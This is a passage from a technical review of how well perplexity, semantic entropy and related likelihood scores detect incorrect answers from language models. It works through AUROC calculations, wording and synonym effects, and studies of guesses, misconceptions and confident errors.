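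The experiment by Cao and colleagues is the best evidence that the questions themselves affect how well perplexity does. For each of their six models, perplexity did better on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, by 0.10 to 0.17. The judge and the decoding rule were the same for both sets, though the number of examples in the prompt differed. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods as part of their review, *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, and found that calibration was also worse on Natural Questions. They suggest that difficult questions, ambiguous questions and questions unlike the training data may all contribute.

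Ambiguity seems a likely explanation, since people type searches without thinking about whether they have exactly one answer. One example question in Cao and colleagues' prompt asks when a television programme will come back, and the reference answer is a date in November 2018. A model could give a sensible answer and still be marked wrong. GPT-4.1 was instructed to judge answers by real-world facts and use the references only as a help, but it would still need to guess which year the question was about. No experiment here separates bad references from questions that the models find hard.

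The HotpotQA results combine the effects of two changes, questions that need several facts and a prompt that supplies passages. A model that copies a name from a passage can be confident even if the name is wrong, so the passages alone may be enough to make perplexity a weaker signal of correctness. Testing this would require asking the same questions with and without passages.

The ranking of perplexity and semantic entropy varies between studies, just as the values do. On TriviaQA, with a model judging correctness, perplexity did better than semantic entropy in tests by Cao and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, but worse for both models that Janiak and colleagues tested. The studies also computed semantic entropy differently. Janiak and colleagues sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1, while the other two groups sampled five. Cao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5,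 which makes the answers more alike.

Semantic entropy loses detail when the samples are few and similar. In the version that Li and colleagues use, it is exactly zero whenever all five answers to a question mean the same thing, so it cannot rank those questions against each other, while perplexity still can. This may give perplexity an advantage on trivia questions, where a model often gives the same answer every time, but the advantage may disappear with more samples. None of the three groups tested this by varying the number of samples.

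### What an AUROC of 0.75 buys

Many of the better results fall around 0.75, and it is not obvious whether that is good enough to use. Suppose that a model has answered 1,000 questions, 600 correctly and 400 wrongly. Suppose also that the scores of the correct and the wrong answers follow two normal distributions with the same variance. For an AUROC of $A$, the distance between their means, in standard deviations, is

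$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For 0.75 this gives 0.95, so the two distributions overlap heavily.

Catching 80% of the wrong answers, or 320 of the 400, requires a threshold 0.84 standard deviations below their mean score. That threshold is only 0.11 standard deviations above the mean for correct answers, so 45.5% of the correct answers also score above it. The reader therefore has to check 320 wrong answers and about 273 correct ones, which makes a little under half of the checks unnecessary.

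The next table gives the same calculation for a weaker and a stronger score.

| AUROC | Correct answers flagged | Total to check | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Accuracy of the unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 411 | 731 | 44% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 273 | 593 | 54% | 80% |
| 0.87 | 136 | 456 | 70% | 85% |

Someone checking answers at random would have to check 800 to find 320 wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.75 therefore saves about a quarter of the work, and 80% of the unchecked answers are correct instead of 60%. That is useful for a score that takes almost no computation. It would not be enough for a program that presents the unflagged answers to people as reliable, since one in five of them is still wrong.

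Real scores are not normally distributed. If the model gave some of its wrong answers very high probability, their scores will be similar to those of its most confident correct answers, and a threshold that catches every error will flag almost every answer. Two scores with the same AUROC can differ a lot in this respect, so anyone who plans to use a threshold should count both the wrong answers it misses and the correct answers it flags.

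## Why the scores respond to wording

A language model assigns a probability to each string it could write, but whether an answer is correct depends on what the string means. "Paris" and "It's Paris" answer a question about the capital of France equally well, yet a model usually assigns them different probabilities. A likelihood score therefore depends on both how likely the model is to give an answer and how likely it is to phrase the answer that way.

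If each string has only one meaning in the context of the question $x$, the two parts separate exactly:

$$\ln p(\text{string} \mid x) = \ln p(\text{meaning} \mid x) + \ln p(\text{string} \mid \text{meaning}, x)$$

The meaning term is the logarithm of the total probability of all strings that express the same answer. The wording term is the logarithm of the share of that total assigned to the string the model wrote. Only the meaning term bears on correctness, because rephrasing an answer doesn't change whether it is true.

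Wording can reverse how two answers rank, as an invented example shows. On one question, a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90, split among many phrasings. The phrasing it writes gets 30% of that 0.90, so its sequence probability is 0.27. On another question, the model gives a wrong answer a probability of only 0.40, but the answer is a name that it nearly always writes the same way. That string gets 95% of the 0.40, so its sequence probability is 0.38. The wrong answer looks more confident, although the model gave it less than half the probability of the correct one.

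AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so wording can lower it only by affecting some answers' scores more than others. Wording can vary much less in a two-word name than in a full sentence, which may be one reason perplexity does well on short trivia answers.

### Synonyms split the probability

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy example about the capital of France, in which they replace the answer "Rome" with "It's Paris" and keep the probabilities the same.

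| Answer | Probability of the string | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| It's Paris | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| London | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Predictive entropy is 0.943 with either version, because the formula treats all strings as unrelated. Merging "Paris" and "It's Paris" leaves two meanings, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and lowers the entropy to 0.325. The difference of 0.618, about two thirds of the original entropy, came from the choice of wording rather than uncertainty about which city is the capital.

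Semantic entropy applies this merging to real answers, in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Kuhn and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, compares two answers at a time, each with the question in front of it. Two answers go into the same group only if each implies the other. The question has to be there because "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France.
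3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$ and compute the entropy over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping by hand on 300 generated answers. It was right for 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about a given passage.

The last step has to be estimated, because nobody can list every possible meaning. The formula Kuhn and colleagues print averages $-\ln p(c \mid x)$ equally over the groups found in the sample, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. With the probabilities in the table, it would give 1.20 instead of 0.33. They call the estimate unbiased, but for that it would have to average over the sampled answers, where common meanings appear more often, instead of over the distinct groups.

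In the original experiments, Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a family of base models from 2022. With the 30-billion-parameter version, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, about half of which the model answered correctly. It beat predictive entropy both with and without averaging over tokens, and its lead over the averaged version grew with the number of samples. Counting the distinct meanings among the ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.79. The model gave an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when it was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. On CoQA, the count had an AUROC of 0.66, much worse than the 0.77 for semantic entropy.

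These results show that merging answers with the same meaning helps a score computed from many samples. The baselines did not include the perplexity of a single answer, so the results do not show that semantic entropy beats it, and later benchmarks have given conflicting results on that comparison. The labels also came from word overlap, which is an imperfect measure of correctness.

A program can use a language model to answer a multiple-choice question by computing the probability of each option and picking the highest. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that an option can lose probability to strings that are not on the list. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but it loses probability to "bathtub", an unlisted and far more common way to express much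 the same idea. A less sensible option such as "puddle" could then get the highest probability. In another example, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a generic prompt, such as "the answer is:". In logarithms, the score becomes

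$$\ln p(y \mid x) - \ln p(y \mid \text{generic prompt})$$

A rare phrase has a low probability after both prompts, so much of the penalty for its rarity cancels. For the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of another set of school science questions. The correction is rough because the probability of "London" after a generic prompt reflects how often London is an answer as well as how people write its name. Dividing by that probability therefore also penalises answers for being common.

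Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) show in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition from unlisted synonyms cannot change the model's choice if all unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the two leading options. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55, "puddle" has 0.35, and all other strings together have 0.10. Even if every one of those strings were a synonym of "puddle", counting them would raise that option only to 0.45, which is still below 0.55.

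Showing the options in the prompt can shrink that total. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions and found that nearly all the probability went to the listed options when the prompt gave them letters and included one worked example. Accuracy did not always improve as more probability fell on the options. Across the prompts they tried on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it rose for the two instruction-tuned models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, but fell for two base models, with a rank correlation of −0.84 for each. The correction by Holtzman and colleagues always helped when the prompt left out the options, but it usually hurt the two strongest models.

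One of their experiments changes the two terms of the decomposition almost separately. They showed models the answer options from MMLU without the question. The probability the models assigned to the options rose from 0% to 67% on average, but accuracy stayed between 24% and 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and the probability on the options by only 3. Seeing the options mostly taught the models which strings to write, while seeing the question mostly affected which answer they preferred.

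Synonyms do compete with each other, but removing that competition does not by itself make a model choose better. It is also hard to remove in isolation, because a prompt that changes how a model phrases its answers can also change the answers. AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers to many questions, which is a different task from choosing between options on one question. Cao and colleagues improved that ranking by merging similar tokens, though only a little on TriviaQA.

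### An average can hide the word that matters

In a full sentence, most tokens say nothing about the fact in question. Suppose that a model answers the *Middlemarch* question with a 20-token sentence that repeats the question and then names an author. It gives 19 of the tokens a probability of 0.98 each, but it is guessing the name, which is a single token with a probability of 0.30. The perplexity is

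$$\exp\left(\frac{19 \times 0.0202 + 1.204}{20}\right) = 1.083$$

This is almost the same as the perplexity of 1.081 for the two-token answer "George Eliot", where the model was nearly certain of both tokens. A name with probability $q$ in an answer of $L$ tokens adds $-\ln q / L$ to the logarithm of perplexity, so the same guess affects perplexity less in a longer answer.

Perplexity can even rank the guess above an answer in which the model gives the name a probability of 0.98. If the rest of that 20-token sentence can be phrased in several ways, the other 19 tokens might get 0.90 each. The sentence's perplexity is then 1.106, which is higher than the guess's.

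One possible remedy is to weight each token by its relevance, meaning how much it contributes to what the answer means. A program can estimate this by deleting one token at a time and using a separate model to measure how far the meaning shifts. If $r_i$ is the shift from deleting token $i$, the weighted version of perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right), \qquad w_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_{j} r_j}$$

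With equal weights, this is ordinary perplexity. The table below is based on assumed shifts of 0.8 for deleting the name from either long sentence and 0.02 for deleting any other token. "George" and "Eliot" have equal weights in the short answer.

| Answer | Perplexity | Sequence probability | Lowest token probability | Weighted perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "George Eliot", tokens at 0.90 and 0.95 | 1.081 | 0.855 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
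| Guessed name at 0.30, 19 other tokens at 0.98 | 1.083 | 0.204 | 0.30 | 2.28 |
| Known name at 0.98, 19 other tokens at 0.90 | 1.106 | 0.132 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

The weighted score separates the guess from the two answers that the model has learned. Sequence probability does not, because the last sentence could be phrased in many ways and so scores even lower than the guess. The lowest token probability works here, but it would fail if an answer had several likely openings. For example, if "It" and "George" were also good openings, the first token "The" might have a probability of only 0.25, which would make a learned answer look like a guess.

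One weakness of relevance weighting is that it depends on a second model, which must detect when a small word such as "not" reverses the meaning. It also doesn't solve the problem of synonyms, and can make it worse by putting most of the weight on the token where the synonyms differ. For example, George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, so a model that can reliably identify the author may still divide its probability between "George" and "Mary".

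Semantic entropy slightly reduces the influence of unimportant tokens because it adds together the probabilities of answers that differ only in those tokens. Kuhn and colleagues expected this benefit but did not test it, and they acknowledge that their score still gives unimportant tokens too much weight.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about averaging in long texts, using a task in which a model must copy a string of zeros and ones. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, when they use greedy decoding. The model's position embeddings, the numbers that encode where each token stands, must be "compact", a technical condition that most embeddings in common use satisfy.

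Suppose there is an infinite string of bits such that the model copies every initial stretch of it correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is below one half. Then for any $\epsilon > 0$ and every sufficiently large length $N$, there is a string $\beta_N$ of that length that the model copies wrongly even though

$$\ln \mathrm{PPL}(\beta_N) < -\ln(1-\gamma) + \epsilon$$

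If the model is completely certain of every bit in the infinite string, $\gamma$ is 0. The perplexity of the strings it gets wrong then approaches 1, the best possible value, as they grow longer.

The proof starts from an earlier theorem by other researchers. If two inputs of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of their tokens, the model's output distributions for them are almost the same. Veličković and colleagues take a long string of $N$ bits that the model copies well and flip one bit, which changes only about $1/N$ of the input. The model's probabilities barely change, so it writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The correct copy therefore has one very improbable bit and $N-1$ probable ones. Perplexity averages the log-probabilities over all $N$ bits, so the improbable bit's effect vanishes as $N$ grows. With 1,000 bits, 999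 of them at probability 0.999 and one at 0.001, the perplexity is 1.008.

The theorem uses the perplexity of the correct copy, which the model did not write. Someone checking an answer without a key could compute only the perplexity of the model's own output. The same argument covers that case, and the result is more worrying. The model's wrong output is the original string, and every bit of it gets nearly the same high probability as before. Because no token is improbable, neither perplexity nor the lowest token probability would reveal the mistake.

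Veličković and colleagues also tested the idea on strings of zeros with and without a 1 at the end. They used Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google, and a small transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings drew closer. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its reply too early.

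The theorem proves that such cases exist but does not show that they are common in question answering, where answers often have only a few tokens and questions are rarely near-copies of each other. The closest everyday equivalent might be a long document in which changing one digit changes the right answer. For long texts, Veličković and colleagues point to an existing variant of perplexity that averages over far fewer tokens and may not have the same smoothing problem.

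### Common words and typical phrasing raise the probability

Language models learn from what people write, so they give high probability to common words and familiar situations. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, measured how much this affects the probability of whole sentences. They used five models trained only to predict words, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, and compared pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". For models that write from left to right, they scored each sentence by summing its token log-probabilities.

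On average, the models scored the sensible sentence higher than its reversed version in 96% of pairs when the reversed version described something impossible, and in 78% when it was merely unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". People's ratings favoured the sensible sentence in 100% and 95% of these pairs, respectively.

But both sentences in such a pair contain the same words, so differences in word frequency largely cancel, which they don't when the sentences have different words. Kauf and colleagues checked whether the score of a sensible sentence predicts the score of its reversed version, which it would not do if the scores mainly tracked plausibility. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.95, depending on the model and the type of sentence, whereas people's ratings had a slightly negative correlation. The scores thus depended heavily on which words were in the sentence. A regression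 also found effects of plausibility, sentence length and, for most of the models, word frequency.

People gave similar ratings to sentences with nearly the same meaning, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", with a correlation of 0.90 between the two versions. The models' scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.56. Switching between active and passive voice affected the models' scores much less, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.93. Using a rarer word for the same thing therefore seems to change the score more than rearranging the sentence.

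AUROC compares answers to different questions, and those answers usually contain different words. The near-perfect result on reversed sentences is therefore a poor guide to how well raw probabilities would separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

Language models can even give an impossible sentence a higher probability than a possible one if its words fit the topic better. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tests models on sets of sentences that differ in a single word. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends in "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". A guest could discover a cure and a medication could not, but "medication" fits the topic much better. In comparisons of this kind, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, in both English and Mandarin.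 The models did far better when the possible word fit the topic and the impossible one did not.

Michaelov and colleagues followed ten sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. Performance on most of the English comparisons generally improved, but on the hardest, between words like "guest" and "medication", it never rose above chance, even in the larger models. In a separate analysis of the English sentences, typical events, related words and frequent words each raised a sentence's probability after accounting for the other two.

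The test sets were small, with 154 English and 57 Mandarin sentence pairs per comparison. They covered only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living being can do, and readers can sometimes take such sentences figuratively. All the models were base models, so these results may not apply to instruction-tuned ones.

"Guest" and "medication" differ in meaning too, so this is not purely an effect of wording. The preference for familiar associations also affects the meaning term, which is the probability that the model will give a particular answer. That probability depends on what people tend to write about a topic, not only on what is true. Merging synonyms or weighting tokens would not rank "guest" above "medication".

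*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) compared models trained with and without differential privacy and found that generated text can be fluent but inaccurate. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single piece of training text and adds random noise to the updates. The researchers trained versions of GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then gave each version the titles of articles and had it write the text. To measure accuracy, one program split the text into separate claims and another checked each claim against the real article.

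On 231 science topics, the private models often wrote text with lower perplexity than the ordinary model. Yet only 53.6% of their claims were supported under the looser of the two privacy settings, compared with 56.1% for the ordinary model. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, the private models repeatedly described a video game. Ramesh and colleagues also report that low perplexity did not predict accuracy among the generated texts, though they show this in a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient.

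The difference in accuracy is small, and the automatic checker's agreement with human annotators was moderate at best. Each passage was also about 80 words long and made many claims, so a single perplexity score covered a mixture of true and false statements. The experiment is good evidence against using perplexity to decide which of two models writes more accurate articles, but weaker evidence about whether perplexity can separate one model's correct short answers from its incorrect ones.

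Veličković and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a model to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones and compared versions saved at different points in training. On strings of the lengths used in training, versions with lower perplexity were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. On much longer strings, the correlation turned positive. The most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities there because it was confident, and confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply.

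### From whole sentences to answers

A question removes some of the influence of word frequency on the answer's score. "Eliot" is a rare word, but it is no longer surprising after a question about who wrote "Middlemarch". Kauf and colleagues scored sentences without any preceding text, so word frequency had its full effect. Their correlations probably overstate how much it affects the score of a short answer.

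The sentences used by Michaelov and colleagues are closer to question answering. In English, both sentences in a pair are identical up to the last word, so the comparison depends almost entirely on how probable that word is in context. This is much like scoring a one-word answer to "Who discovered the cure?". Word frequency and relatedness still mattered in these pairs. But the sentence isn't about any particular cure, so there is no fact for the model to recall. If the answer to a trivia question appeared many times in training, the model's knowledge of it may easily outweigh a preference for common words. Otherwise, that preference could decide which name the model writes, and a wrong name that fits the topic would have an advantage.

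The benchmark results also suggest that wording does not hide the effect of meaning on perplexity when answers are short. If it did, perplexity could not have sorted trivia answers by correctness as well as it did for Cao and colleagues.

A more direct test would be to take many trivia questions, word each answer in several ways, and have a model score every version. If scores varied much more between answers than between versions of the same answer, wording would matter little. None of the studies discussed here ran this test. The closest is Kauf and colleagues' comparison of synonymous sentences, which included no questions and used models from 2023 or earlier.

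## Why a false answer can get a high-confidence score

Even after accounting for differences in wording, a likelihood score measures how strongly the model tends to give an answer, not whether the answer is true. The score doesn't reveal every error, even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with a probability of 0.9. About 10 of them are wrong. Because all 100 have the same score, a threshold either accepts them all, including the errors, or flags them all, including the roughly 90 correct answers. Finding the errors requires information other than the score, such as a source to check the answers against.

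A perfectly calibrated model might give 100 answers a probability of 0.9, of which 90 are correct, and another 100 a probability of 0.5, of which 50 are correct. Pairing each of the 140 correct answers with each of the 60 wrong ones makes 8,400 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 4,500 pairs and ties in 3,400. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.74. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore have an AUROC well below 1, and it could reach 1 only if it gave every answer a probability of 0 or 1.

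### Guesses and persistent errors

A likelihood score exposes an error better when the model spreads its probability over many answers than when it concentrates it on one wrong answer. A model that guesses a birthday by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is a surprisal of 5.9 nats. If the model instead gives one wrong date a probability of 0.95, the surprisal is only 0.05 nats, the same as for a correct date with that probability. Sampling more answers exposes the guess, because the dates differ. It doesn't expose the second kind of error, called a persistent error, because the model gives the same wrong date nearly every time, so semantic entropy misses it too.

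Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of a guess in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The word has one D, but the model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. This error falls between a guess and a persistent error. If the model splits its probability evenly between 2 and 3, each answer has a perplexity of 2, the same as a correct answer with two equally likely phrasings.

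### Facts that rarely appear in the training text

Kalai and colleagues explain why training a base model leads to guesses. Their simplest case concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Each question $c$ has one correct answer, drawn at random, and a set $E_c$ of wrong ones, which for a birthday has 364 members. All the training text is true. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, and let $\mathrm{sr}$ be the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate then satisfies

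$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to all responses above a low threshold with the share of real text those responses make up. If 20% of 100 million examples about birthdays concern a birthday that appears in no other example, the bound is about 18% minus $\delta$.

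A model can memorise a fact it has seen once, but it can only guess at facts it has never seen. Alan Turing devised an estimator in which the share of a sample made up of items seen only once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If many facts appear only once in the training data, many more probably never appear. The model could reply "I don't know" whenever it is asked about those, but that would be a poor prediction of text in which people usually give an answer.

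Training should also keep $\delta$ small, because if $\delta$ were not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down by the same factor would improve the model's predictions of the training text. However, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports an intervention that deliberately makes a model less calibrated but reduces its errors, by concentrating its probability on well-learned facts.

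A likelihood score should catch the errors that Kalai and colleagues' theorem describes, though they do not test this. Nothing in the training text favours any date for an unseen birthday, so a model that predicts well spreads its probability over the whole year. If it gave one date a probability of 0.95 each time it was asked for an unseen birthday, $\delta$ would be large, unless the model was underconfident elsewhere. Birthdays the model has memorised get a probability near 1, so perplexity would separate them from the guesses almost perfectly.

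Few real questions have answers as arbitrary as a birthday. When asked who won a physics prize, a model can strongly favour one famous physicist without having seen who won. These guesses spread probability over fewer answers than guesses about birthdays do, and are probably harder to detect.

The theory also covers only some errors. An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), finds no statistical reason for training to cause errors on facts that appear more than once in the training data. Widespread misconceptions appear many times, so they need a different explanation.

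### Misconceptions in the training text

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, so a model that matches the text also matches the truth. That assumption fails when people repeat a mistake. If nine in ten texts that answer a question give the same wrong answer, a model that predicts the text perfectly gives that answer a probability of 0.9 and the right one at most 0.1. The model is calibrated to what people write, so a likelihood score ranks the wrong answer above the right one. Kalai and colleagues list copied errors as a further cause of false output and note that post-training removes some of these errors.

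TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) measures how often models repeat human falsehoods. One question asks who was the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. The reference answer is Claudette Colvin, who did so nine months before Rosa Parks. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi found in *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) that Llama-3-8B-Instruct persistently chose Parks. They suggest that the Parks version is more common online, but they based this on web searches and did not examine the training data.

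Some answers marked wrong are less clearly errors. The same model was asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, and it chose the answer that the mouse will probably ask for a glass of milk. This happens in a well-known picture book, but the reference answer is about fat and sugar.

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) measured how well average log-probability, which has the same AUROC as perplexity, detects wrong answers. Across three models, its AUROC was 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.77 to 0.81 on TriviaQA, as one would expect if misconceptions get high probability. But TruthfulQA answers are often whole sentences, so differences in wording may also have lowered the AUROC there. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity, averaged over several tokens, reached 0.73 to 0.76 on TruthfulQA, so the activity contained information about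 correctness that average log-probability did not capture.

### Consistency and correctness

Ganesh and colleagues separated guesses from persistent errors by changing the prompt in ways that should not affect the answer. They tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions and took the option with the lowest perplexity as each model's choice. For TruthfulQA, they tried 50 orders of the six worked examples in the prompt. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they tried 20 orders of the answer options. For Wiki-FACTOR, where the model must pick the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, they used ten automatic paraphrases.

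They call a question consistent for a model if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same choice at least 80% of the time. A model that switches between two options must pick one of them for at least about 89% of the versions to meet this threshold.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how consistently they answer. Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct both answered about 35% of the Med-HALT questions correctly, whatever the order of the options. Yet reordering the options changed the first model's choice at least once on 61% of the questions, and the second model's on only 31%. On a question about a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease, the base version of Llama-3-8B changed its answer with the order of the options, while the instruction-tuned version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

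Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether the detection scores are related to correctness and to consistency. For each model, they computed the average score of its correct answers and of its incorrect ones. They used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the 16 differences between these averages tended to fall on one side of zero. They then did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. The table gives the p-values for two of the scores. The one they call "entropy" measures how evenly the model rates the answer options, so it is not token entropy.

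| Questions | Perplexity, correct against incorrect | Perplexity, consistent against inconsistent | Entropy over options, correct against incorrect | Entropy over options, consistent against inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.899 | <0.001 | 0.063 | <0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 0.039 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Med-HALT | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.404 | <0.001 |

They conclude that detection methods find consistency, not correctness. The perplexity results on TruthfulQA fit this conclusion, but on Med-HALT perplexity also separated correct from incorrect answers. A narrower conclusion fits both results. A score that tracks consistency helps to find errors when most of them are guesses, because wrong answers are then less consistent than right ones. It stops helping when the model repeats most of its errors consistently, as it did on TruthfulQA.

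The p-values only weakly support even that claim. If all 16 differences had the same sign, the p-value would be about 0.00003 no matter how small the differences were. The paper reports neither their size nor their direction. An appendix repeats the analysis with a consistency threshold of 70%, and the p-value for correctness on Med-HALT rises to 0.072. Changing the threshold should not affect which answers are correct, so something else must have differed between the two analyses.

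The multiple-choice format also makes the question sets hard to compare. On Med-HALT, the score covered only an option's label, while on TruthfulQA it covered a whole sentence, so wording could affect it. A model may also change its choice when the options are reordered, because it favours a certain position or label, so some of the inconsistency on Med-HALT may have little to do with medicine. And a model might never write the option it picks if it had to answer without a list.

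### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A false answer can also get high probability when the same model gives the right answer under a different prompt. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, extended the work to more prompts. Both papers use the same procedure:

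1. Ask the question with three worked examples, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer if all six replies match the reference exactly.
2. Ask again with a different opening, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and just one worked example. Keep the cases where the greedy answer is now wrong.
3. Measure the model's certainty in the wrong answer and compare it with a threshold.

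In *HACK*, three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters passed the knowledge test on about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one third of Natural Questions. With the new prompts, they then gave wrong answers to 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions. Even an instruction to be factual could cause an error. Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean at first, but placed it in the Pacific when told to give replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision".

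Both papers measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. They use only the first token because later ones were often highly probable whether or not the answer was right. For a certainty measure $C$, the threshold is the value of $t$ that minimises

$$\#\{\text{wrong answers with } C > t\} + \#\{\text{correct answers with } C < t\}$$

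Simhi's teams set the certainty threshold using equal numbers of wrong and correct answers. With the natural proportions, correct answers would have outnumbered wrong ones and lowered the threshold, so more errors would have counted as certain.

In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions had a certainty above the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The earlier paper found 10% to 40%. Errors on known questions were rare, however. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Mistral-7B made 691 such errors on TriviaQA with the child's prompt, against 18,916 correct answers. About 20% of the 691 errors had a first-token probability above the threshold, so there were about 140 high-certainty errors, or 0.7% of the known questions.

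An answer can also be labeled "high certainty" without having a high probability. The threshold for Mistral-7B in that test was a probability of only 0.5. The paper's examples of high-certainty errors from base models have probabilities of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49. Instruction-tuned models tend to be more confident when wrong, and their examples range from 0.89 to 0.99.

With any imperfect confidence score, some wrong answers land above the best threshold. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.75 means that 32% of wrong answers land above that threshold. The range of 9% to 43% is therefore about what ordinary overlap between the two distributions would produce, and is not by itself evidence of a special kind of error.

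The papers answer this objection by checking whether the same questions produce high-certainty errors under two different prompts. They measure the overlap as the number of questions that produce such errors under both prompts, divided by the number that do under at least one. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the overlap was 35%, compared with 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. But the least certain errors also overlapped by 29%, so most of the overlap seems to arise because a model's certainty about a question carries over between prompts. The evidence is stronger for the instruction-tuned version, where the overlap was 31% for the most certain errors and 16% for the least certain.

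### Did the model know the answer?

Some experimental evidence supports the knowledge test. Simhi and colleagues added a vector to the models' internal activity to shift it from the pattern typical of wrong answers towards that of correct ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had failed all six times. The gap shows that the two groups differ, but the known questions are, by selection, ones where changing the prompt can change the answer, so it is not surprising that changing the internal activity can also correct it.

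A model can pass the test, and so "know" an answer, without being very certain of it. Suppose one token decides the answer, and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3. The greedy answer is right because the right token is more likely. Sampling at temperature 0.5 raises that token's probability to 0.84, so there is a 43% chance that all five samples are right too.

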